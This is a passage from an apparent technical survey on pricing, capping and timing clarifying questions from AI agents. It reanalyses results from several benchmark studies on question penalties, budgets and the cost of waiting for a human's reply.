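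Later work that trained dialogue systems by trial and error often used a constant penalty instead. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) trained a telephone service for finding restaurants in Cambridge with a reward of 20 for success minus 1 for every turn. An extra turn was therefore worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by at least 5 percentage points. *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) started from the same figures "for consistency with previous work". *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) justifies its constant penalty with the assumption that "shorter dialogue is better", which doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

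Ultes and colleagues did question the default reward for success. If the reward is too large, they argue, a system learns to ignore its own irritating behaviour, such as asking people to repeat themselves. If it is too small, the system offers unsuitable results before it knows what the user wants. For six search tasks with simulated users, they chose new rewards by hand, looking for the point where a larger reward stopped improving the success rate. The new values ranged from 14 to 47, which makes the penalty for one turn equivalent to a drop in the success rate of 7.1 percentage points at the smallest reward and 2.1 at the largest.

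The penalty was highest for Cambridge restaurants, the task with the highest success rate, and lowest for laptops and San Francisco restaurants, the two tasks with the lowest success rates. The tuned penalties reflect what the learning algorithm needed to find a good strategy, not differences in the value of people's time.

The results from Ultes and colleagues also give a reason to set the training penalty separately from the scoring penalty. The laptop system trained with the default penalty succeeded in 44.6 percent of dialogues and took 7.5 turns, while the one trained with a lower penalty succeeded in 54.6 percent and took 8.7. Deducting 5 points a turn from both gives net scores of 7.1 and 11.1. The system trained with the lower penalty therefore scores better even under the higher one, as it does in the other four tasks where they lowered the penalty. A designer can train with a low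 penalty if it produces a better agent, but should still score the agent with a penalty that reflects the value of the person's time.

### Dong and colleagues' price sweep

Few of these penalties have a solid basis, so it helps to see results at several. Dong and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on their two guessing games with five different per-question penalties. They compared their value-of-information agent with agents that never ask, always ask a set number of questions, or ask until the model's stated confidence reaches a threshold.

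| Price per question | Value-of-information agent | Best alternative | Always five questions | Never asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (confidence 0.9) | not listed | 0 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (confidence 0.9) | not listed | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions) | 3.65 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (confidence 0.5) | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) | −4.60 | 0 |

(The published table lists never asking only at 0.20, but an agent with no questions has the same score at every price.)

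The value-of-information agent wins at the three lowest prices and loses at the two highest. The alternatives had some advantage, because Dong and colleagues picked the best of nine settings at each price after seeing the scores. But never asking needs no tuning, and it did best at 0.20. Whether the agent should ask therefore depends on the price, which a reader who saw only the row for 0.01 or only the last row would miss.

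The scores for five questions lie on a straight line, as they should for an agent that behaves the same way at every price:

**net score = 6.4 − 55 × price**

The line crosses zero at a price of about 0.116. Above that, asking five questions is worse than asking none.

An agent that asks five questions per game loses 55 times the penalty for one question, because each score covers eleven games. The accuracies and question counts in the paper's appendix reproduce its published scores if each score is the sum of ten animal games, worth 1 each, and one diagnosis, worth 10.

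This gives the two games the same total stakes, but it puts 50 of the 55 questions in the animal games, so those games mostly determine the break-even penalty for the mixture. In the appendix, five questions raise Gemini's accuracy from 1 to 16 percent on animals and from 6 to 29 percent on diagnoses, which is 3.0 and 4.6 percentage points per question. The break-even penalty is 0.03 per question in the animal game and 0.46 in diagnosis, a fifteenfold difference. Most of that difference comes from the reward scale, and only a little from how informative the questions were.

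The exact price at which asking five questions ties with never asking is uncertain, because the sweep and the appendix have different scores for the same model and games. At a price of 0.05, the five-question agent scores 3.65 in the sweep and 1.75 in the appendix, while never asking scores 0 in the sweep and 0.70 in the appendix. With the appendix's accuracies, the two strategies tie at a price of about 0.069 instead of 0.116. At a price of 0.10, five questions would therefore beat never asking according to the sweep (0.90 against 0) but lose to it according to the appendix (−1.00 against 0.70).

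The runner-up at a price of 0.20 also looks doubtful. The agent that stops at a confidence of 0.5 drops from 3.64 to 2.28 when the price rises from 0.05 to 0.10. If it behaves the same way at every price, its score falls linearly and should be about −0.44 at 0.20. That is better than the value-of-information agent's −0.96 and far better than the −4.60 that the paper lists as second best. This quick check works for any agent that ignores the price.

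### When the rule gives the wrong answer

An agent that follows the ask-if-worth-it rule with accurate estimates should never do worse, on average, than one that never asks, because it can always decline to ask. The score of −0.96 is therefore probably due to errors in the estimates.

The appendix shows where some of the loss arises. When Dong and colleagues set the penalty at 0.05, Gemini asked 4.2 questions per animal game and guessed right 15 percent of the time, for a net score of −0.06 per game. Never asking scored 0.01. In the diagnosis game, Gemini netted 4.65, compared with 0.60 for never asking. This gain made up for the losses in the animal games, so the combined score doesn't show that Gemini would have scored higher by never asking about animals at that penalty.

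It did at least respond to the penalty. As the penalty rose from 0.01, its questions per animal game fell by about half, from 8.5, while its questions per diagnosis fell only from 7.6 to 7.0. This is the right pattern, because the stakes are higher in diagnosis. GPT-4.1 barely reacted, going from 11.8 to 11.5 questions per animal game. An experimenter can't assume that an agent will adjust its behaviour just because its decision rule includes the penalty.

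One published animal game suggests that the agent asks too much because it overestimates the value of a question. After the first answer, the listed confidence in the best guess was 5 percent, and the estimated value of a question was 0.26. But a yes-or-no answer can at most double the chance of guessing right, so at 5 percent confidence a question can't be worth more than 0.05.

Accurate estimates would cause the opposite problem, because under the rule the agent judges each question on its own. Suppose all 100 animals are equally likely and the penalty is 0.05 per question. A perfect first question halves the list and raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 to 2 percent. That gain of 0.01 is smaller than the penalty, so the agent should not ask. Yet seven such questions are enough to identify the animal. Their penalties would total 0.35, leaving a net score of 0.65, compared with 0.01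 for guessing immediately. Under the rule, the agent would ask only if fewer than 20 animals were left, and it can't narrow the list that far without asking questions.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their agent, which also estimates only one question ahead. It affects any task where several answers are useful only in combination, which could include a booking with three unknown details that must all be right. On such tasks, a gated agent may stop asking even when the benefit of a short series of questions would far exceed their total penalty. Running a few fixed-length alternatives alongside it, as Dong and colleagues did, lets the designer tell whether the penalty was too high or the agent stopped too early.

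## Limiting questions with a budget

A designer who can't justify a price per question can limit the number of questions instead. The designer then doesn't have to decide how many points of success a person's answer is worth, and "at most two questions per booking" is easy to explain to a customer. But every limit implies a price, which is often harder to see than a stated one.

A *hard cap* sets a maximum number of questions for each task. Zhang and colleagues cap optional messages at one, two or three per session. An *average limit* lets the agent ask more on some tasks if it asks less on others. Rajput and Vogelstein use one in training. A *shared limit* gives the agent one allowance of steps for everything it does, so a message to the human uses a step it could have used for the work. Shao and colleagues set this limit at 30 steps in Collaborative Gym.

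### The price inside each limit

Under a hard cap of two, an agent can ask two questions without penalty but can't ask a third, even if the answer would turn certain failure into success. If it needs only one question, it has no reason to save the other, because an unused question is worth nothing once the task ends. Even within the cap, asking one question can use up the chance to ask another. For example, if the airline agent may ask only once and asks about the cabin, it has to guess the flights.

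A cap also doesn't ensure that the questions within it are worth asking. With a cap of one, Zhang and colleagues' agents still sent 0.84 optional messages per session. A comparison with an autonomous configuration has to charge for those messages like any others.

An average limit works much more like a price per question. Let R be the task reward, C the number of questions, and d the limit on the average number of questions. The agent needs a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that makes the average of R as large as possible while keeping the average of C at or below d. The standard method, due to Lagrange, replaces the limit with a charge λ for exceeding it, and maximises

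**average R − λ × (average C − d)**

The term λ × d is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The remaining term is the average of R − λC, which is the net score with a price of λ per question. If the best policy with free questions already stays within the limit, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ has to rise until the average number of questions falls to d.

This λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, also measures how much reward a slightly larger budget would add per extra question. Let V(d) be the best average reward possible with an average of d questions per task. If the best policy at price λ asks d questions on average, its net score is V(d) − λd. No policy that averages d′ questions can have a higher net score, so V(d′) is at most V(d) + λ(d′ − d). Therefore, λ is the slope at d of the graph of reward against budget.

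Suppose that 50 of 100 booking requests include every detail and the other 50 lack two details, both of which the agent needs to book correctly. If the agent may ask an average of one question per booking, it can ask two questions about each incomplete request and get all 100 bookings right. If it may ask at most one question per booking, it fails on all 50 incomplete requests, assuming it never guesses the second detail correctly. Any price between 0 and 0.50 per question gives the same result as the average limit, because asking both questions earns a reward of 1.

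The choice between an average limit and a hard cap also depends on whose time the designer wants to protect. An average limit suits a support team that shares the questions, since only the total affects its workload. A hard cap is better for protecting individual customers, because an average limit still allows six questions to one customer whose booking needs them.

Rajput and Vogelstein's results give a rough idea of the price implied by an average limit. They trained two models at each of three limits, and each figure below is the average of the two models.

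| Average limit | Questions asked per problem | Hidden tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 70.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 75.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.97 | 77.1 |

Each additional question adds about 18 points of tests passed between the first two rows and about 8 between the last two. These slopes are uncertain, because the two models trained at a limit of 0.5 differ by 3.6 points, more than the gain from 0.75 to 1.0. At limits of 1.5 and 2.0, the multiplier stayed at about zero, so there was effectively no penalty for asking questions, and accuracy rose no further.

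The multiplier λ from Rajput and Vogelstein's training runs can't replace this calculation. They rescale the reward and question signals to the same spread before combining them, so λ isn't in points of tests passed per question.

They also enforce the limit only during training. A model trained to ask 0.25 questions per problem did so on the validation problems but asked 0.417 on the test problems, two-thirds over its budget. One of the two models with a limit of 1.0 asked 1.072. A study that uses an average limit should therefore report and charge for the number of questions asked in the final test.

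Training improved the models' coding as well as their questions. On problems where the model asked nothing, it passed 73.7 percent of tests before training and 81.1 percent after training with a limit of 1.0, though the problems in the two groups may differ. Comparing a trained model that asks questions with an untrained autonomous one would therefore probably overstate the benefit of the questions, because some of the improvement would come from better coding.

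When questions and actions share a step limit, the reward an agent loses by asking a question varies from task to task. If the agent would finish the booking in 12 of its 30 steps, it loses nothing by asking. If it needs all 30, one question uses up the step that would have saved the change, and the agent loses the entire task reward. Questions therefore reduce the reward most on the longest tasks, although answering them may take the person no more effort.

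### When the questions run out

A study that sets a limit must also specify what happens when the agent reaches it. The experimenter can refuse further questions and let the agent keep working, make it submit its best guess immediately, or end the run and count it as a failure.

The same cap on questions can lead to very different scores, depending on what happens after the agent reaches it. Suppose the airline agent has used its only question on the flights and still thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the traveller wants economy. If it must guess, its expected score is 0.70. If the run counts as a failure, the score is zero. If the experimenter refuses the question but lets the agent continue, it might find the preference in an old booking and do better than 0.70.

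Zhang and colleagues state the budget in the prompt at the start. Once the agent has spent it, the software blocks any further optional question and tells the agent to proceed with the information it has, policy defaults and its own judgment. If the agent keeps asking, it receives a fixed reply that the user has no time for more questions. The blocked questions never reach the simulated human, so they add nothing to the human cost.

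Some agents still don't stop asking questions, and the software then replaces their message with a statement that they can't make further progress. For three GPT models on the retail, airline and telecom tasks, the rate of these replacements was 6.2 percent with a cap of one question, 3.8 percent with a cap of two and 2.6 percent with a cap of three. Some of the reward lost under a tight cap may therefore be due to agents handling refusal badly rather than to missing answers.

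In addition to the average limit on questions, Rajput and Vogelstein set a hard cap of six turns, and a model that reaches it without submitting code scores zero. Shao and colleagues are more lenient when the agent reaches their limit of 30 steps. They count the task as delivered if the shared editor contains anything, and score what is there.

### Caps of one, two and three questions

The most detailed results on hard caps come from Zhang and colleagues, who tested eight models in four customer-service domains. The table gives average task rewards on a scale from 0 to 100.

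| Optional messages allowed | Task reward | Total reward kept (%) | Gain from asking kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 72 | 0 |
| One | 42.3 | 86 | 49 |
| Two | 45.4 | 92 | 71 |
| Three | 46.6 | 94 | 80 |
| No limit | 49.4 | 100 | 100 |

An agent that asks no optional questions earns 35.4 points, and unlimited asking adds 14.0. Caps of one, two and three questions lower the reward by 7.1, 4.0 and 2.8 points, so a cap of one loses about half of what asking adds. According to the paper's abstract, the caps keep 86 to 94 percent of the reward. These percentages make the losses look small because they include the points an agent earns without asking optional questions. A ban on optional questions would keep 72 percent by the same measure.

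The share of the gain, which Zhang and colleagues also report, is the better figure for judging a cap. It varies widely between domains.

| Domain | Gain from unlimited asking (points) | Kept with one (%) | Kept with two (%) | Kept with three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 21.5 | 35 | 56 | 76 |
| Airline | 10.5 | 20 | 55 | 65 |
| Telecom | 7.6 | 34 | 71 | 76 |
| Shopping | 16.4 | 93 | 101 | 96 |

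Shopping raises the average considerably because bundling works well there, so a cap of one removes very little of the gain. In the other three domains combined, a cap of one keeps only about 31 percent of the gain. The airline figures are the least certain, and their interval for a cap of one includes zero.

In shopping, a cap of three even raised the human cost by 10 percent compared with no limit. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to stating the budget in the prompt, since a cap alone can't cause extra questions. Some agents apparently took the allowance as a suggestion to use it. Llama-4-Maverick rarely asked shoppers anything without a limit, but under the cap it sent 0.36 more messages per session and earned 3.3 more points.

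The choice of cap also implies a price per message. Raising the cap from one to two adds 3.1 points and 0.61 messages per session, or about 5 points per message. Raising it from two to three adds 1.2 points and 0.45 messages, or about 2.7 points per message. A designer who stops at two is therefore acting as if the price of a message to the person is at least 2.7 points.

The implied price can be much higher for a particular model. In telecom, GPT-6-Astra gained 12.8 points when the cap rose from one to two and another 5.9 when it rose to three. At a price of 3 points per unit of human cost, its net score was highest with a cap of three, of the tested settings. Grok-4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B did best with two, and the other five models with one. But choosing the cap separately for each model raised the average net score by only 0.9 points over the best common cap, so a study that compares models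 can reasonably use the same cap for all.

The loss also depends on how freely the simulated human gives out information. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6-Astra on 60 retail, airline and telecom tasks with two sets of instructions for the simulated user. A cap of one lowered the reward by 20.0 points under their own instructions, which have the user give details only when asked, and by 2.5 points under the benchmarks' original instructions. The sample is small, but a designer could make the same cap look very harmful or almost harmless by rewriting the simulator's prompt.

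A cap on questions works better than telling the agent to ask sparingly and concisely. The instruction cut the human cost by 16 percent and lowered the reward by 2.4 points, while a cap of three cut the cost by 36 percent and lowered the reward by 2.8 points.

Models also responded to the instruction very differently. In retail, it cut GPT-6-Astra's human cost from 3.36 to 1.93 units per session, but GPT-4.1's only from 7.42 to 7.07. In telecom, Llama-4-Maverick's cost rose from 2.64 to 3.57. An experimenter who uses such an instruction doesn't know in advance how tight a limit they have set, or whether it is the same for each model.

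A cap on the number of questions makes it easier to see differences in which questions models choose to ask. Zhang and colleagues added their value-of-information gate to three GPT models that already had caps. The models asked almost exactly as often as before, but their reward fell by 4.5 points on average, so the gate must have let through worse questions or disrupted the models in some other way.

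The case for caps is weaker in interactive research, where the agent searches a collection of documents for the answer to a question. The simulated user holds between 2 and 20 further clues and normally reveals one per request, so bundling helps much less than in shopping. In tests with five models, caps from one to eight saved an average of 15.6 percent of the human cost and reduced the share of correct answers from 32.7 to 29.6 percent. The loss was about 7 points per unit saved, compared with about 2 in customer service. At a price of 3 points per unit, the caps did no better than having no cap.

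Part of the explanation may be that there were few excess requests to cut. Agents without an experimental cap averaged only 2.85 units of human cost per research session. Every request costs at least one unit, so they made fewer than three requests on average, and the larger caps can rarely have mattered. The published average combines the larger caps with caps of one and two, so it is a poor guide to how a tight cap would perform. Even the "unrestricted" agents had a limit, because the environment answers at most ten requests.

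### When a larger budget lowers success

Giving an agent a larger question budget can make it less successful. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, found that success on airline and retail tasks peaked at intermediate budgets, then levelled off or declined. The effect was strongest in the airline domain. An agent that used its questions well wouldn't do worse with a larger budget, because it could leave the extra questions unused.

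Their agent works with a second model, the *clarifier*, which reads the conversation after each tool call and decides whether to ask the simulated user a question. For this test, they varied the maximum number of questions and replaced the clarifier's usual behaviour with what they call forced sampling. Average success rose from about 15 percent with no questions to over 21 percent at the best budgets.

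The "intermediate" budget here is large, at 16 questions. A budget of two shortened runs from 24.2 steps to 22.1 but didn't raise the success rate. Success grew as the budget went from 6 to 16, and runs at 16 took 23.6 steps, including the questions. Beyond 16, runs lengthened to 25.1 steps with no matching gain in success. Deng and colleagues suggest that the extra exchanges fill the agent's context with distracting material. This is plausible, since the agent has to reread a longer conversation before each action, but the test doesn't separate this from other effects of asking too much.

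A budget of 16 may not suit other agents. The agent tested was Qwen3-8B, a small model that succeeded on only 18 percent of tasks even when the user stated everything at the start, so missing information was seldom its only problem. The 50 airline tasks are also too few to locate a peak precisely. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the first message was the most valuable, at about 8 points, and the average reward was highest with no limit.

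In both studies, the value of a question depends on how many the agent has already asked, but that value peaks at different points. A designer who tests only a budget of two could conclude that asking is useless for Deng and colleagues' agent, although a larger budget helps it. A designer who compares only zero questions with unlimited questions could miss a cap that improves the task reward even without a penalty for the person's time. A sensible test therefore includes several budgets between zero and unlimited. *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents* (2026) argues for a similar approach, measuring how an agent's usefulness grows as the user becomes more involved.

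### Thirty steps for work and conversation

Collaborative Gym shows that a shared limit can be hard to interpret. Shao and colleagues first posted the study in December 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Agents built on four models from 2024 each had 30 actions to plan a trip, write a section on related research or analyse data. In the gated configuration, messages to the simulated partner counted towards the 30.

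Shao and colleagues report that collaborating agents delivered fewer results than autonomous ones, but the results they delivered were better. The table averages the four models and uses the stronger gated agent, which first decides whether to act, send a message or wait. The last two columns count every missing result as zero.

| Task | Delivered, autonomous / gated (%) | Quality when delivered, autonomous / gated | Quality over all tasks, autonomous / gated |
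|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 90 / 81 | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Related research | 96 / 95 | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.64 |
| Data analysis | 96 / 85 | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.37 / 0.35 |

When missing results are counted, the gated configuration loses most of its advantage in travel planning and falls behind in data analysis. If only the quality of delivered results were counted, it would look better on all three tasks, even with free questions. The net score should use the last column, because an empty editor is a failure for a user who needs a travel plan.

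The shared limit can't be the main reason for the missing results with most of the models, although Shao and colleagues say in their introduction that teams sometimes failed to finish within it because of poor communication or coordination. Their appendix shows that almost none of the gated runs with GPT-4o or GPT-4-turbo in travel planning and data analysis reached 30 actions, yet between 11 and 27 percent of their results were missing. A separate allowance for messages would have made little difference to those runs.

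The analysis of individual failures points to other causes. The agent ignored the human's messages in 46 percent of cases, repeated or omitted actions in 33 percent, and asked for things the human had already told it in 26 percent. Allowing more steps wouldn't make an agent read its messages. When 99 real people worked with the GPT-4o agent, all 150 sessions delivered a result, because the participants made sure the task got done. So the lower delivery rate may be due as much to the simulated human's passivity as to collaboration itself.

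A separate allowance could matter more for Llama-3.1-70B. In travel planning, 42 percent of its gated runs reached the limit, although 34 percent of its autonomous runs did too. The allowance could also improve quality without changing the delivery rate. When GPT-4o wrote about related research with a partner, a quarter of the runs reached 30 actions, but 97 percent delivered something. Some of those drafts were presumably unfinished, and a few more steps might have improved them.

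Whether messages should count toward the step limit depends on why the limit exists. If 30 steps represent a real constraint, such as a deadline or a computing budget, messages should count because talking to the human uses up some of it. If the limit exists only to stop endless runs, it should cover only the work, with a separate cap on contacts. Zhang and colleagues' research environment sets separate limits of 100 actions and ten answered requests. Either way, the study should report how often each configuration reached the limit, because a difference in results has to be interpreted differently if only one configuration ran out of steps.

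## Charging for the time spent waiting

Neither a price per question nor a cap on questions depends on how long the answer takes to arrive. A simulated human usually answers at once. In the tasks of *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026), an agent asks by ending its run with a one-line question, and the test software supplies the answer and restarts the agent on the same machine. In *From What to Respond to When to Respond* (2025), a study of timing in conversation, the simulator prompt states explicitly that the agent may take minutes to reply but the user responds "without any delay".

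When the simulated human answers instantly, the experiment favours the gated configuration, because only that configuration would otherwise have to wait. Instant answers also hide differences between gated designs. An agent that asks four questions one at a time, stopping work for each answer, finishes about as quickly as one that sends all four together and keeps working, though with a real person the first agent might take all afternoon.

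### How long people take to reply

Logs from real coding sessions give some idea of what the default leaves out. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers worked with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, reports that the median gap before a developer's next message is about 86 seconds, while the mean is 39.5 minutes, about 28 times as long. One gap in ten is longer than about 15 minutes, and one in a hundred is longer than 11 hours. Only about one gap in twenty lasts more than an hour, but those gaps contain roughly 90 percent of the total idle time.

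A delay cost adds one more deduction to the net score:

**net score = task reward − price × human cost − delay weight × added time**

The *delay weight* is the charge for each unit of time that waiting delays the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that the autonomous configuration scores 0.40 and the gated one scores 0.70 with two contacts at a price of 0.05 each. The gated configuration can then lose up to 0.20 to delay and still match the autonomous one. If the agent stops for both answers and each takes the median 1.4 minutes, the two configurations break even at a delay weight of about 4.3 per hour, so almost any reasonable charge for delay leaves the gated configuration ahead. If each answer takes the mean 39.5 minutes, they break even at about 0.15 per hour.

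When the loss grows in proportion to time, the mean is the right figure because a few very long waits cause proportionally large losses. But the mean from these logs is probably too high for clarifying questions, because many of the gaps began when the agent had finished its work and ended when the developer came back the next day with a new request. A designer who uses these figures should treat the long gaps as an upper limit.

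Waiting also has a computing cost. Agents save money by reusing stored work on the conversation so far, but that work expires. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in GitHub Copilot records from June 2026, the agent could reuse 90 percent of its input on average while it worked without interruption, but only 55 percent when it resumed after a new message from the user. An experiment in which the simulated user answers instantly may miss this expense too.

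### Charges for waiting, searching and asking

Wang and colleagues combine these costs in a model of a procurement manager whose agents each handle one purchase. Each agent doesn't know one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. It can look for the requirement in old orders, ask the manager, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

Time passes in periods, each long enough for one search or one unit of other work. In each period the manager is available with probability *a*, whatever happened in earlier periods. Let T be the expected number of periods until the answer, including the period in which it comes. One period passes in any case, and with probability 1 − a the manager is away and the agent is back where it started. So T = 1 + (1 − a)T, which gives

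**expected wait = 1/a**

A manager who is available half the time takes two periods on average, and one who is available a quarter of the time takes four. The model has four charges.

| Charge | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Delay weight, w | Every period in which the task is unfinished |
| Search cost, c | Every search of the records |
| Submission fee | Every question sent, for the interruption |
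| Answer fee | Every answer, for the manager's time |

The total cost is the sum of all four. Every task in the model ends with the correct result, so the task reward is constant and the design with the lowest cost has the highest net score. This makes the model suitable for comparing gated designs. It doesn't include an agent that guesses the requirement incorrectly, so comparing these designs with an autonomous configuration would require adding the task reward back in.

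Consider an agent that has finished its other work, has already asked, and finds the manager away. If it does nothing this period, it still faces the answer fee and an expected wait of 1/a periods, each charged at w. A search costs c and may make the answer unnecessary. Let q(k) be the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures. The agent should keep searching when

**q(k) × (answer fee + w/a) > c**

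The chance q(k) falls with each failure, because failures suggest that the requirement isn't in the records at all. If it is there with probability p, and one search finds it with probability α when it is there, then

**q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)**

In Wang and colleagues' example, w and the answer fee are both 1, a is 0.5, c is 0.1, p is 0.6 and α is 0.5. Avoiding the manager's answer is worth 1 + 2 = 3. The first search succeeds with probability 0.30 and is worth 0.90, far more than its cost of 0.1. After four failures, the next search succeeds with probability 0.043 and is worth 0.13, still slightly more than its cost. After five, it is worth 0.07, so the agent stops searching and waits for the manager. If the manager were available in only one period out of ten, avoiding the answer would be worth 11, and the agent would stop after seven failures instead of five.

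The submission fee doesn't appear in this rule because the agent has already paid it. The fee has a large effect, but only before the agent asks.

| Submission fee | Failed searches before the agent asks |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

The agent keeps searching even after five failures when the fee is 60, because a success would still save the fee. With a fee of 1.5, it asks at once and keeps searching while it waits. If a study merges the two fees into one price per question, there is no way to distinguish these situations or to price a question that the agent withdraws before anyone reads it.

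### Work that goes on during the wait

During a *blocking wait*, the agent can do nothing useful until the answer comes, while during an *overlapping wait* it has other work to do. The same reply time can delay the task much more in the first case than in the second, so a study should charge for the time a wait adds to the task rather than for the length of the wait.

Suppose the agent asks straight away and has x periods of independent work left. The wait adds nothing if the answer arrives during those periods. With probability (1 − a)^x it doesn't, and the agent then waits another 1/a periods on average. The expected added time is therefore

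**(1 − a)^x ÷ a**

If a manager is available a quarter of the time, the expected idle time is 4 periods with no other work, 2.25 with two units of other work and about 1.3 with four.

Other work can also change when the agent should ask. Wang and colleagues compare two agents that differ only in whether they have one unit of other work left. Every charge is 1 except the charge for a search, which is 0.1. The manager is available half the time. The requirement is in the records with probability 0.5, and a single search settles whether it is there. The agent with no other work should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the manager has to answer in half of cases. The agent with work left should ask immediately, because an answer can arrive while it works, whereas a search would use up a period of its own time. The manager then has to answer in 75 percent of cases.

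This is a saving only if the work doesn't depend on the answer. An airline agent waiting to hear which cabin to book can look up the rules on changes, but if it chooses a flight based on business-class fares, it may have to start again. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value as work proceeds. They removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks, let the agents start, and supplied the missing information at a fixed point in the run. The table gives the share of tasks on MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, that agents solved at least once in three attempts.

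| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input data |
|---|---|---|
| After 10% of the run | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that keeps working without knowing the goal has lost most of the benefit of the answer by 30 percent of the way through the run. Gulati and colleagues conclude that input data stay useful until about halfway, although by then the advantage over no answer is only three points on this benchmark. The agents didn't know that an answer was coming, so they had no reason to postpone the steps that depended on it. An agent waiting for an answer could leave those steps until last and might lose less. But a study that lets agents work while they wait has to measure the task reward under that delay, because it can't get the same result by subtracting a charge for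 time from the reward in runs with instant answers.

Some simulators already test how agents use waiting time. *AsyncTool* (2026) gives an agent several tasks and delays the replies from its tools, to test whether it switches to another task. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) gives the simulated user a fixed thinking delay plus typing time, at 30 to 60 words a minute, and lets the agent reason during both. A 20-word answer at 40 words a minute takes half a minute to type. This model is reasonable for a user who is already at the keyboard, but it doesn't cover one who is away.

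### A design that asks more and costs less

An agent that keeps searching after asking a question may find the requirement before the manager replies. Wang and colleagues examined whether letting the agent withdraw the question in that case helps. They used the charges from the comparison above and an agent with one unit of work left.

If the agent can't search after asking, its best plan is to search first and ask only if the search fails. If it can withdraw and search instead, its best plan is to ask at once, work if the manager answers, and search if the manager is away. The published totals are 3.60 without withdrawal and 3.55 with it, and they break down as follows.

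| Expected cost | Without withdrawal | With withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Submission fees | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Answer fees | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Searches | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Delay | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| Total | 3.60 | 3.55 |

Withdrawal raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 0.50 to 0.75 and doubles the expected number of questions sent. The design without withdrawal would therefore look better in a study that counted only questions or answers, but the design with withdrawal has the lower full cost. Finishing sooner saves 0.75, just enough to outweigh the extra demands on the manager.

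If the delay weight were slightly lower, below about 0.93 instead of 1, an agent with the option to withdraw would also do better to search first, and the two designs would behave identically. But when Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches and varied the amount of work and the probabilities, withdrawal lowered the best achievable cost in every setting, by 1.9 to 6.6 percent on average. In 19 to 40 percent of settings, it also increased the number of answers the manager had to give.

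### Several agents waiting for one person

When several agents share the manager, who answers at most one question per period, they wait longer because they have to queue. Suppose two agents are both blocked, with delay weights of 4 and 1, and the manager is available half the time. If each agent had its own manager, both would wait two periods on average, for a total weighted delay of 8 + 2 = 10. If they share one manager, who answers the more urgent question first, the other agent waits four periods instead of two, which raises the total by 2, to 8 + 4 = 12. Answering in the opposite order would raise it to 18. In general, sharing between two blocked agents adds the smaller delay weight divided by a, the fraction of the time the manager is available. Wang and colleagues call this increase the "pairwise price of shared attention".

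Waiting time grows quickly when agents queue for the same manager. At this availability, ten blocked agents with a delay weight of 1 would wait a total of 20 periods if each had its own manager, and 110 if they shared one. An experiment with a separate simulated human for each task would produce only the lower figure.

The best order can even depend on which other tasks are waiting. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the manager should answer task A before task B when only those two are waiting, but B before A once a third task joins them. A search of the records is likely to turn up A's requirement, so the manager can let that search run and save an answer for the third task. Such reversals occurred in only 2 percent of 3,942 random cases and changed the best decision in 0.8 percent.

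### Which rule does worst depends on availability

Wang and colleagues used these pairwise costs to build a policy that coordinates all the agents. They tested it on 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks, in which the manager was available always, half the time or a quarter of the time. They compared it with a policy that plans for each agent separately, and with simpler rules. Always Ask never searches, and sends the most urgent question whenever no other question is pending. Search Once Then Ask has each agent finish its other work, search once, and ask only if that search fails. The table shows how far each policy exceeded the lowest possible cost, on average.

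| Rule | All cases (%) | Manager always available (%) | Available a quarter of the time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated policy | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Separate planning | 1.24 | 0.87 | 1.49 |
| Always Ask | 30.9 | 6.3 | 60.1 |
| Search Once Then Ask | 43.1 | 55.5 | below 55.5 |

(The paper has no separate figure for the last cell, but it identifies constant availability as the worst case for that rule.)

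Always Ask is close to the best possible rule when the manager is always available, while Search Once Then Ask is very wasteful. When the manager is often away, Always Ask is the worse of the two. A researcher who tested both rules with the usual, always-available simulated human would choose Always Ask, which is the wrong choice for a busy person.

The coordinated policy requires an estimate of the manager's availability. On a subset of 144 cases, its average excess rose from 0.10 to 0.74 percent when that estimate was 0.2 too low, and the worst case reached 10.3 percent. Planning for each agent separately did slightly better than the 0.74 percent average, at 0.53 percent. These losses are small compared with those of the simple rules.

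In a second test, language-model agents had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could meet an unstated delivery limit. The agents extracted quotes, calculated costs and searched packets of documents in which most of the limits were decoys. A scripted manager gave the correct limit when asked. Wang and colleagues ran ten groups of four tasks in each of four settings, using the model gpt-6.1-sol. The agents made no mistakes in the 640 supplier choices or the steps leading up to them, so costs differed only because of when the agents searched, worked and asked.

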